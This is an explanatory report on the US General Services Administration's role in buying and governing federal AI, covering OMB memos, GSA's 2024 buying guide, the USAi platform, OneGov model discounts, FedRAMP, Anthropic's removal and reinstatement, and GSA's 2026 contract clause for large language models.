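# The General Services Administration and the White House rules on federal use and purchase of AI

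## What is GSA, and how did it support the 2024 AI memos?

The General Services Administration (GSA) is the US government's central buyer and landlord. It runs contracts that other agencies use to order common goods and services, manages federal buildings, and operates shared technology services. In April 2024, GSA said its property totaled nearly 370 million rentable square feet and that it oversaw more than $100 billion in purchases.

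The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the Executive Office of the President. It prepares the president's budget and tells agencies how to manage themselves, often in numbered memos (M-24-10 is the tenth of fiscal year 2024). Broadly, OMB writes the rules on using and buying AI, and GSA runs much of the purchasing system that agencies use. GSA must also follow OMB's rules, like any other agency.

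An OMB memo binds agencies because it carries the president's authority over the executive branch. Congress had also told OMB to issue guidance on AI, in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. OMB enforces its memos largely through reporting. Agencies send it plans, inventories and waivers, and publish most of them. A memo gives the public no rights, so someone who lost a benefit because an agency ignored OMB's AI rules would have to sue under another law.

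GSA's best-known buying channel is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts for which GSA has already checked the vendors and negotiated prices and basic terms. A contracting officer at another agency can order from a vendor directly, without running a full competition. For a mid-sized purchase, the officer normally compares at least three schedule vendors. For a large one, the officer sends a request for quotations, usually through GSA's eBuy website, and picks the best offer. The order is a contract between the buying agency and the vendor, so the agency can add its own requirements to GSA's basic terms. The information technology part of the schedule alone offered over 7.5 million products and services in 2024.

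The main dates are these:

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- March 28, 2024: OMB issues M-24-10, on how agencies govern and use AI.
- April 29, 2024: GSA publishes a guide to buying generative AI.
- September 24, 2024: OMB issues M-24-18, on how agencies buy AI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- April 2025: OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21, and M-24-18 with M-25-22.

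### What M-24-10 asked of every agency

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, signed both 2024 memos. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), issued as M-24-10, gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer to promote its use of AI and oversee the risks. The two dozen large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, including GSA, also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The agency's deputy head had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. Within 180 days, every agency had to submit to OMB and publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. Each agency outside defence and intelligence had to publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year.

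The most demanding deadline was December 1, 2024. By then agencies had to apply a set of minimum practices to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, or stop using any system that didn't comply. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was safety-impacting if it could threaten life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed dozens of uses that it presumed to be in one of these categories, such as controlling a dam or screening tenants.

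Nine practices applied to both categories. Before using a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who had not worked on its development review the results. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, repeat the review at least yearly, train the operators and tell the public about it. Agencies had to follow six more practices for rights-impacting AI, including checking for discrimination, notifying people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, offering them a human review and a way to opt out.

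OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year for a particular use. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer who could grant waivers was also responsible for promoting AI, though the officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and the agency had to publish a summary.

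None of this gave GSA a task of its own. M-24-10 mentions GSA once, in a footnote encouraging agencies to share code through existing channels, including GSA's AI Community of Practice. The table at the end of the memo assigns all ten of its actions to "each agency" or to each of the large agencies. Young relied on an interagency council for coordination, which OMB would lead with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The council was to promote shared templates, collect lessons learned and circulate technical resources.

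M-24-10 only made recommendations about buying AI, such as keeping enough rights over government data to avoid vendor lock-in (dependence on one supplier that makes switching too costly). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) rescinded the memo about a year after its release.

### The 2024 buying guide

GSA's main AI product of 2024, an AI acquisition resource guide, came from the executive order. Section 10.1(h) gave the head of GSA 180 days to make it easier for agencies to access government-wide contracts for certain kinds of AI, which had to include generative AI and specialized computing infrastructure. GSA was to coordinate with OMB and work with defence, homeland security, intelligence and space officials. The order mentioned a resource guide only as one example of how GSA might improve access, but GSA's blog post *Generative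 AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide now available* describes the section as asking for a guide.

The 180-day deadline fell on Saturday, April 27, 2024, and GSA published the guide the following Monday, April 29. FedScoop's *GSA releases generative AI resource guide for federal purchasers*, a trade press report from the same day, also traced the guide to the executive order. M-24-10 had come out a month earlier, and GSA referred readers to it for the specific requirements on agencies.

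GSA's *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide* is a website for contracting staff in civilian agencies, most of whom are not technologists. It opens with a plain explanation of generative AI, its benefits and its risks, then gives examples of government uses. The long middle part covers procurement in eight steps, from forming a team to monitoring the product after purchase. The guide then provides a list of contracts to buy from, a part on computing hardware, a dashboard of past federal purchases and a page of links. GSA called it version 1.0, invited corrections through the code-sharing site GitHub, and disclosed that its team had used generative AI for rough first drafts of a few sections.

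The guide is not binding. GSA thought it was too early to name "best practices" and offered its points as things to consider, though some of the advice is quite definite.

GSA told buyers to define the problem before considering products. A contracting officer should form a team of programme staff, engineers, and security and privacy officials, and involve the agency's chief AI officer. The team should write down what it wants to fix before it writes requirements. GSA noted that this step alone may show that the agency already owns a suitable tool, or that the problem is not worth the money.

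GSA advised agencies that "the fastest acquisition may be no new acquisition." Generative AI was already appearing in the office software, cloud platforms and consulting contracts that agencies held, so an agency might need only a higher subscription tier or a few more credits. GSA cautioned that the new use has to fall within the scope of the existing contract, and that the quickest route can lock the agency in to its current supplier. The second caution is in slight tension with the advice, because an agency that keeps extending existing contracts will seldom find out what a competitor could offer.

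GSA recommended small trials in a "sandbox", a test environment separate from the agency's working systems. An agency team can set one up on a cloud platform it already uses, often for less than the amount that triggers fuller contracting procedures. The team can compare several models on tasks that resemble the real work, then use the results to write contract requirements. Each sandbox needs its own security and privacy review before any data goes in.

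The data section has the longest list of questions, and they are probably the most useful part of the guide. Some are about where the vendor's training data came from and what biases it is likely to contain. Others are about the agency's own information, including whether the vendor stores what staff type in and what it may do with it. The list also covers who owns the output, whether anyone will use it to train another model, and who owns the model once the contract ends. An easily overlooked question is whether the model could combine harmless pieces of information into an answer more sensitive than any of them.

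For security, GSA steered buyers to cloud products authorised by FedRAMP, the GSA-run programme that reviews cloud services for federal use. The agency must still authorise the product on its own network, but FedRAMP authorisation can speed up that decision.

GSA's advice on costs was more cautionary. Vendors charge by subscription, usage, feature tier or a mixture of these, and usage charges can climb without warning. According to GSA, one process left running overnight on a cloud platform can use up a programme's monthly budget. It recommended spending ceilings, technical alerts and invoices detailed enough to check. It also told buyers that AI companies rarely gave discounts, so list prices were a realistic basis for estimates. The advice on list prices was reasonable in April 2024, but GSA's own price agreements with AI companies made it outdated in 2025.

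The guide shows some signs of haste. In the hardware section, the Trade Agreements Act entry mostly repeats the one before it, on semiconductor restrictions. GSA gave contracting officers questions to ask but no model contract clauses, a gap that matters more in practice.

### An example: buying a chatbot

Suppose a civilian agency wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about a grant programme. Following the guide, the contracting officer first assembles the team and states the problem, such as callers waiting 20 minutes for answers the agency has already published. The team then checks whether the agency's cloud contract already includes a suitable model.

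If it does, the team builds a sandbox, loads only the published grant rules, and asks two or three models the same hundred typical questions. Staff who know the programme grade the answers. Because the public will use the tool, the team also tests it on phones and checks that people with disabilities can use it.

The questions about data come next, including whether the use could affect anyone's rights. The answer to that question can change the whole project. A chatbot that explains the published rules probably falls outside the M-24-10 definition of rights-impacting AI. If the agency lets the chatbot decide who is eligible, the definition applies, and the agency must follow all fifteen minimum practices, including notifying people it turns down. The officer needs to settle this before writing the requirements, because the agency will depend on the vendor for much of the documentation.

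Then the officer estimates the cost of, say, 40,000 conversations a month at 1,500 words each, with an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens (the units vendors use to meter text). GSA told buyers to think of a token as one word, which gives 60 million tokens and a monthly bill of $600. English text runs to roughly four tokens for every three words, so the bill would be nearer $800, before any reseller's fee or cloud platform charge. The sums here are small, but an estimate that is about a quarter too low matters in a contract with a fixed ceiling.

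If the existing contract doesn't cover the work, the officer can look for vendors on the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA lists them in its online catalogue and will survey the market for an agency free of charge. No government-wide contract existed for generative AI alone in 2024, so the officer would use the general technology schedule or another large technology contract. The order should set a spending cap, limit what the vendor may do with callers' questions and require regular performance reports. After the award, the team stays together to monitor the answers, handle complaints and check for changes in the vendor's terms.

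### After the order was revoked

GSA had promised to keep the guide up to date. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the site still carried version 1.0, which cited the order and referred readers to M-24-10. It is unclear what happened to the guide later. GSA has since marked its April 2024 press release as archived, but that label applies only to the release. The guide quickly lost its policy basis, since both the order and M-24-10 were gone by April 2025.

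### GSA's part in M-24-18

OMB had promised separate rules on AI contracts in M-24-10 and issued them six months later. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024) required agencies to identify every contract that supported their rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by November 1, 2024, and to bring them into compliance by December 1. Agencies also had to seek terms that would let them change suppliers and, as far as practicable, had to require vendors to report serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours. OMB only recommended, as a best practice, that agencies bar vendors from training AI on agency data without the agency's consent.

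This time OMB gave GSA a modest role. The council of chief AI officers had to consult GSA and its AI Community of Practice when deciding what purchasing information agencies should share, such as sample clauses, templates and accounts of failed purchases. GSA, working with OMB and the councils, "should explore" ways to keep agencies sharing this information, for instance through a web-based repository open to all executive agencies. "Should explore" is a weak instruction, and the memo's schedule of deadlines has no entry for GSA. Yet in an appendix, OMB advises agencies to do their market research with the resources "housed on GSA's platform", as if the repository already existed. OMB did not make the repository a firm duty until 2025, in M-25-22.

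A working group on recurring problems in AI procurement had to send its results to GSA's IT Vendor Management Office, which advises agencies on technology purchases and had helped with the 2024 guide. Agencies comparing generative AI products could use GSA's resources to work out which tasks their staff would most often use the products for.

A definition in the memo may have mattered more to GSA's business than any of these. Young set extra rules for generative AI bought for general use, and the definition expressly included purchases through the Multiple Award Schedule and government-wide contracts. An agency that ordered a general-purpose chatbot for several of its offices through GSA's catalogue therefore had to require the vendor to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI output, document how it had trained and tested the model, and hand over the results of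 red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The agency had to do this even though GSA had already negotiated terms with the vendor.

The memo may have changed little in practice. Except for rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems, it applied only to solicitations and renewals from March 23, 2025, onward. OMB replaced it less than two weeks after that date.

### The AI Community of Practice and training

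Both 2024 memos mention the AI Community of Practice, a network GSA has run since 2019 in which federal employees from any agency can share their experience with AI projects. It cannot set rules. OMB used this existing network for sharing code under M-24-10 and for advice on purchasing information under M-24-18.

GSA also trains federal staff in AI, partly because of the AI Training Act of 2022. That law required OMB to provide, in coordination with GSA, an AI training programme for the people who buy and manage federal technology. GSA has delivered courses through the Community of Practice, with separate tracks for acquisition staff, leaders and technical staff. The Federal Acquisition Institute, a training body within GSA, has its own list of introductory AI courses for contracting officers, which the 2024 guide recommends.

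In M-24-18, Young urged agencies to give staff incentives to attend the training and set out what it should cover. Buyers should learn to spot AI in products that vendors do not advertise as AI, test vendors' claims, recognise when a system will not exchange data with others, and plan for how AI will affect the federal employees who have to work with it.

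## What did the 2025 memos and the AI Action Plan ask of GSA, and what has it delivered?

OMB gave GSA firmer instructions in 2025 than in 2024. They are in M-25-22, the memo on buying AI that OMB director Russell Vought issued on April 3, 2025, to replace M-24-18. In July the White House gave GSA two larger jobs in America's AI Action Plan, its programme for speeding up the development and use of AI. GSA has visibly acted on the Action Plan by launching a shared AI platform and negotiating very cheap access to the leading models. Its work on the memo is much harder to follow from outside government.

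### The guides and the repository

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) gave GSA 100 days, until July 12, 2025, to develop a plan for releasing public guides to AI procurement. The guides were to explain which legal authorities, purchasing approaches and existing contracts an agency could use, and the benefits and drawbacks of each. The memo set no deadline for the guides themselves, so GSA could meet the July deadline without publishing any.

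GSA also had 200 days, until October 20, 2025, to build a web-based repository on buying AI. In 2024, OMB had only asked it to explore the idea. Vought suggested that agencies contribute standard contract clauses and the prices they had negotiated for common AI systems, but he did not require them to contribute anything. He limited access to executive agencies. That makes sense for negotiated prices, which a vendor's competitors would want to see, but the public has no easy way to tell how much the repository contains or whether GSA finished it on time.

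The tasks are in sections 3(f) and 3(g) of the memo, although the table at the end lists them under 3(e) and 3(f), which seems to be a numbering error.

Vought kept the more specialised guidance for OMB, which was to write "playbooks" on particular kinds of AI, such as biometrics, generative AI and specialised computing infrastructure. GSA's 2024 guide had already covered generative AI and computing infrastructure, but OMB would now take over those subjects, while GSA kept the more general job of explaining contracts and procedures.

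### The procurement toolbox and the sharing programme

The White House published the Action Plan alongside three executive orders. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) described the package as a push for federal agencies to buy and deploy AI quickly.

The plan calls for an "AI procurement toolbox" that GSA would manage in coordination with OMB. The toolbox should let any agency easily choose among several models, and customise them, while complying with privacy, data governance and transparency laws. Agencies should also be able to browse a catalogue of other agencies' AI uses, based on OMB's existing inventory. Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the toolbox as intended to make the way agencies adopt models uniform.

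GSA's other job was to lead an "Advanced Technology Transfer and Capability Sharing Program" to quickly move AI capabilities and use cases between agencies. The plan lists both jobs as recommended actions and sets no deadline for either.

The toolbox is probably a label for several services rather than a separate product. The best evidence for a separate product is a vendor document from the reseller Carahsoft, which lists the launch of a central "AI Toolbox" on January 28, 2026, on platforms like Buy.GSA.gov and AI.gov. Carahsoft is not very reliable on dates, though. In the same document, it gives September 1, 2025, as the date M-25-22 starts applying to new solicitations, but the memo's 180-day period ran to September 30.

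GSA has tied services with other names to the plan. It announced its USAi platform as a way to advance the Action Plan, and GSA (2025) described its first price agreement with Anthropic in much the same way. Together, these services do most of what the White House asked of a toolbox. USAi lets agencies try and compare models, the Multiple Award Schedule and OneGov let them buy AI, and FedRAMP checks the security of cloud services.

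USAi also partly delivers the sharing programme, because GSA built it once and then set up separate environments for partner agencies. But it mainly shares access to commercial models, which is easier than moving a tool that one agency has built, with its data connections and security approvals, into another agency's systems.

### USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free platform where agencies can test and use models from several AI companies. Staff can use the models through a chat window, and developers can connect their own software to them. Agencies can also compare models on the same task before deciding what to buy.

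Zach Whitman, GSA's chief data scientist and chief AI officer, explained the reasoning behind USAi in MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026). Many agencies have contracts with only one or two of the large cloud companies, which limits the models they can use. USAi gives them baseline access to the leading labs' models, along with GSA's own evaluations and data on how staff use the system. Whitman said GSA did not mean USAi to compete directly with industry, but GSA has elsewhere called it an alternative to commercial solutions.

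The platform probably matters most to small agencies. One such agency told GSA that it could not have had such capabilities without it. GSA chose the comment for its own publicity, but the claim is plausible because small agencies have few engineers and little bargaining power.

USAi was initially free, but agencies now have to pay for it. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported the coming change in April, and in May Whitman said GSA was still working out with agencies what to charge. By early September, GSA's website listed a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). GSA did not give Will details of the fee. If it is the same for every agency, it will take a larger share of small agencies' budgets.

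Whitman presented the free period as a way to gather data. Nobody knew what an agency gained by giving every employee a chatbot, and agencies were reluctant to buy thousands of licences to find out. The data showed a wide gap between heavy and light users, and he concluded that the government should pay for usage instead of flat-rate licences.

(US)AI is a Maryland software company with no connection to GSA's similarly named platform except as a GSA vendor. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported its agreement in October 2026.

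### The schedule and OneGov

On August 5, 2025, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule, which gave agencies an established way to order them. Their low prices came from OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide agreements with technology companies.

Agencies have traditionally bought commercial software through resellers that negotiate with each agency separately, so two agencies could get different prices and terms for the same product. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates once with the company that makes the product, and every eligible agency can order at that price. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said agencies still need resellers for work such as installation, integration and cybersecurity.

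The first AI offers cost almost nothing. GSA and the companies have since extended or replaced them:

| Company | First offer | Offer as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, until September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage, until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, extended to October 31, 2026 | 40% off usage, announced October 27, 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, extended twice | Same offer, until February 28, 2027 |

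GSA announced Anthropic's original price in 2025 as $1 per agency, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gave it as $1 per user. An agency with 100,000 staff would pay $1 under the first price and $100,000 under the second, though even the higher figure is tiny for software on that scale.

Under OpenAI's new agreement, agencies now pay for the tokens they use, at half the usual rate. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI is also waiving its $15 monthly fee per user. The deal has no minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can use it too.

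Anthropic agreed to similar terms in October. Its *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says the discount covers its enterprise product, its government product and direct access for developers, and will extend to purchases through cloud companies in the coming months. Google has kept its $0.47 offer for now. Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) reported that the second extension came just after the first had expired.

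Agencies mostly welcomed the programme. Early on, FedScoop found that many agency technology chiefs were ready to use it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services became the first agency to use the OneGov agreement with Amazon Web Services.

GSA's estimate of the savings grew from $1.2 billion in July (Edwards 2026, *Mike Lynch*) to over $1.6 billion by mid-August (Robles 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*). In September GSA put the total at about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

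GSA did not explain in its September announcement how it calculated these savings. The AI savings come to about $400 for each employee with access. If GSA compared the $1 offers with the list price for everyone they covered, it counted savings on many licences that agencies would never have bought. Having access is also different from using it. In May 2026 a GSA official said that about 120 orders had brought AI to 3.4 million people, while OpenAI reported a little over a million users across federal, state and local government. An agency that would have paid full price did save money, but the total is probably a poor measure of how much less the government spent.

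### FedRAMP

Agencies need security approval to use an AI product, even a low-priced one. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal staff. These services go through FedRAMP 20x, a newer process that relies more on automated checks. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) lists FedRAMP 20x and USAi as services that support the whole government.

Anthropic's products show how the routes differ. The government version of Claude became generally available on September 30, 2026, at FedRAMP High, the level for the most sensitive unclassified data. The ordinary enterprise version was still going through 20x for Moderate authorisation in late October.

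Critics worry about the quality of FedRAMP's reviews. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, notes that the program was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Cloud companies also pay the outside assessors who check their security claims. This conflict of interest predates the AI push, but a faster process with fewer staff makes weak assessments harder to catch.

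### The removal and return of Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over guardrails on the military's use of Claude, President Trump directed agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA announced the same day that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, citing the president's directive and its own responsibility under the AI Action Plan. GSA gave no findings of its own about Claude's performance, security or price.

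The removal lasted about a month. A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, and GSA (2026) withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's earlier status. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, the judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against the company on August 27. The judge ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech.

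Two months later GSA signed the new OneGov agreement with Anthropic, and agencies can again order Claude through the schedule. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, noted that the company's legal fight with the Pentagon was still going on, but its relations with other parts of the government appeared solid. Anthropic said that weekly use of its government product had grown about eightfold since February.

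An agency that relied only on Claude would have had almost no warning in February. Access to several models through USAi reduces that risk. But the more agencies rely on GSA's central channels, the more easily a president can cut off a supplier across the government at once.

### Do the discounts conflict with M-25-22?

Vought required contract terms that protect agencies against vendor lock-in, such as data portability and clear pricing. In a footnote, he also listed vendor practices that agencies could reward when comparing bids, including pricing without bulk deals, minimum spending, exclusive discounts or other incentives that concentrate spending with one vendor. GSA's first OneGov offers were steep, temporary discounts available only to government.

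GSA's agreements do not break the rules. The footnote describes what agencies can consider but is not binding, and GSA made agreements with several competing companies. But the first offers fit poorly with the memo's reasoning, because an agency that can have a product for $1 has little reason to ask what it will cost in two years or how hard it would be to stop using it.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, has made the fullest case against the promotional prices. In a March 2026 paper quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she argued that the real costs come later, once staff depend on a tool and the agency has less power to negotiate. Staff can become dependent even without technical barriers to switching, because people build up projects and habits around one chatbot and most would rather keep it than start again. Tillipman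 also pointed to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which warns agencies about vendors that bid below cost to win business and recover their losses on later contracts. She advised agencies to secure good terms while prices are low and to build the capacity to leave a vendor.

Dudley drew a similar lesson from the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the government under President Biden after a series of cyberattacks.

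GSA replies that agencies needed a way to try AI before committing to a long procurement. Stanton has also argued that scattered buying is the real reason the government loses leverage, because each agency negotiates alone and ends up with different terms. On this view, the government is in a stronger position with one agreement per company and several companies to choose from than with dozens of small contracts.

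The 2026 renewals partly support both sides. Tillipman predicted that agencies would lose their leverage at renewal, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to large discounts with no minimum spending. Competition among three companies with similar products probably helped. The new terms also follow Vought's footnote more closely than the old ones did, since an agency can move its work to a rival without paying for unused licences.

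However, the cost to agencies has risen from almost nothing to a substantial amount. A percentage discount also gives them limited protection if the company can raise the list price.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff who each use two million tokens a month, at an illustrative list price of $10 per million. With OpenAI's 50% discount, the agency pays $100,000 a month for what used to cost it $1 a year. If 500 of those staff (5%) start using coding agents that each use another 50 million tokens a month, the monthly bill more than doubles, to $225,000.

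Wilkinson raised the same problem. The analyst firm Gartner says usage pricing makes costs hard to predict because vendors disclose too little about how they count and bill tokens, and Forrester warns that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the spending. Whitman seems well aware of this and has urged agencies to control their usage centrally. GSA's 2024 guide also recommended spending ceilings and alerts, which agencies had little need for while the price was $1.

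The next test will be whether GSA can negotiate better renewal terms for Google's offer by the end of February 2027, when the current extension runs out. Carahsoft's sales page for Gemini said that customers would have to renew at a per-user price when the promotion ended. That would be the kind of flat-rate licence that Whitman wants agencies to move away from.

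## What terms does GSA put into contracts for AI?

Since October 19, 2026, GSA has had a standard clause for contracts in which the government buys a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It sets terms for who may use the government's data, how accurate the model should be, when an agency can test or suspend it, and who pays if the contract fails. GSA published two drafts in 2026 before the final text.

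### What OMB left to each agency

In M-25-22, Vought told agencies what their AI contracts should achieve but left the wording to them. Agencies had to bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, or on the AI's output, without the agency's explicit consent. They had to secure the right to move their data to another supplier and to test a system while using it. Vendors also had to tell the agency before adding new AI features to a product it had already bought.

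This approach lets an agency fit the terms to the purchase, but it also leaves each agency to negotiate alone. OneGov was meant to solve that problem for prices.

OMB added to the list in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo carried out President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for LLMs that agencies buy. A model should be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and it should be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not favour what the order calls "ideological dogmas", such as diversity, equity and inclusion. If an agency ended a contract because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor would pay to remove the model.

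M-26-04 required agencies to write the two principles into new LLM contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies. They also had to collect basic documents from each vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works.

### The March draft

GSA released its first draft on March 6, five days before that deadline. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI, not only LLMs. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule at the next update and gave companies two weeks to comment. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026), a law firm's alert to contractors, called the clause surprising and noted that GSA had not used the traditional rulemaking process.

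GSA's draft went well beyond M-25-22. Vought had told agencies to favour American AI, but the draft prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. GSA also claimed ownership of any custom work a vendor did for the government, and required a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies.

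The ban on refusals would have made it hard for companies to enforce limits on military use like Anthropic's. GSA released the ban a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in the dispute over those limits, but may have written it before the dispute escalated. The draft is dated February, and Holland & Knight (2026) traced the first version to January.

Industry quickly objected to the clause's broad scope, unlimited licence and ban on foreign components, which extended to open-source data and research (Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). On March 19, a day before comments were due, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and dropped the clause from the coming Schedule update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), an alert from the law firm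 Wiley.

### The June draft

GSA published a revised draft of the clause in the Federal Register on June 17 and took comments until August 3. The draft applies only to LLMs that process government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes several new protections for vendors. They would not have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation, and GSA would have to give them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before terminating a contract for cause.

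In March, GSA asked vendors only for "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. Kramarczyk and Robbins noted that the June draft left those words out, which made the clause stricter on this point.

GSA received over 75 comments. Palantir, which sells data platforms to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the clause entirely, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir argued that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice.

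### Issuing the clause as a class deviation

GSA released the final text of the clause on September 28 as a class deviation, an approved departure from acquisition regulations for a whole category of contracts. This let GSA use the clause before completing a formal rulemaking.

Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, had set up the process in January, when he approved a series of deviations to rewrite GSA's own contracting rules (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Contracting officers can use the new text immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, which was October 19 for the AI clause. They can also add it to an existing contract if the vendor gets something of value in return ("appropriate consideration"). A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the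 permanent regulation.

For a company that wants to sell AI through GSA, a deviation works much like a regulation. The main difference is that GSA can issue or withdraw a deviation without the full public comment process. Koses promised a formal rulemaking with a comment period, but GSA has not set dates.

It is slightly odd that GSA used this process to add a long new clause, because the order behind Koses's memo was meant to cut procurement rules down to the essentials. Koses did allow new language that an executive order or OMB memo requires. That covers some of the AI clause, but GSA would find it harder to justify the parts that go beyond OMB's instructions.

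Palantir's objection about authority is therefore unresolved. GSA can reply that the deviation binds only its own contracting staff. But other agencies order through GSA's contracts, so the clause will still affect much of the government.

GSA set November 6 as the date for the Schedule update containing the clause. According to Law Zava's blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the clause was still a deviation as of late November, with formal rulemaking to follow.

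The main terms changed as follows:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data | Purchases of products with a material LLM feature that handles government data |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | The principles, without "commercial efforts" | "Reasonable efforts" at factual accuracy |
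| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Other companies | Contractor responsible for its AI providers | Duties depend on each company's role | Duties apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

### Which purchases it covers

The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It normally does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another Wiley alert, describes the clause as "self-deleting" in such cases, so a contracting officer can include it by default without binding vendors it doesn't apply to.

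This change partly answered an objection from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' trade group. GSA's June draft had used a test of whether an LLM would "process" government data. The coalition's August comments said this test was ambiguous and could cover too many contracts (CGP, 2026).

But the narrower scope leaves a gap. Suppose a consultant hired to review an agency's spending pastes the agency's files into the consulting firm's own LLM chatbot. The clause probably does not apply, because the agency didn't buy the chatbot and its staff cannot use it. The agency would have to rely on the contract's other confidentiality terms, unless the contracting officer had specifically extended the clause to the firm's internal tools.

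GSA's final clause covers more office software than OMB's M-25-22, which largely exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors. GSA's March draft used a definition of AI from a 2022 law with the same exemption. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to widen the exception for commercial products in the June draft, but GSA expressly included document and productivity tools with LLM features in the final clause.

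GSA had a good reason to include AI features built into other software. An assistant in an email program can often read more sensitive material than a separate chatbot, which sees only what staff type or upload. But software companies sell these products to millions of customers on standard terms, and they now need different terms for the federal government. An agency that buys an office suite but does not use its AI features should be unaffected.

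### Data and "government usage context"

M-25-22's main data rule is about training AI. GSA's March draft also barred vendors from using government data for advertising, sales or business strategy, and limited when their staff could look at it. In the final clause, GSA's terms override any conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

Vendors also learn about the government's work from how it uses a product, even without reading any documents. If a sanctions office suddenly sends ten times its usual number of requests, the vendor could guess that new sanctions are coming. GSA calls this kind of information "government usage context".

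GSA used the phrase in March without defining it. The final definition covers records that exist because the government used the LLM, if they reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can qualify as a group even if none would alone.

Jessica Tillipman, who criticized GSA's promotional prices, had proposed a very similar test at a GSA listening session in July. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she welcomed the change but said a lot of work remained to protect sensitive information without making products worse or driving vendors away. The line will be difficult to draw because vendors need usage records to send bills, find faults and detect misuse, and the same records can show which offices are busy and when.

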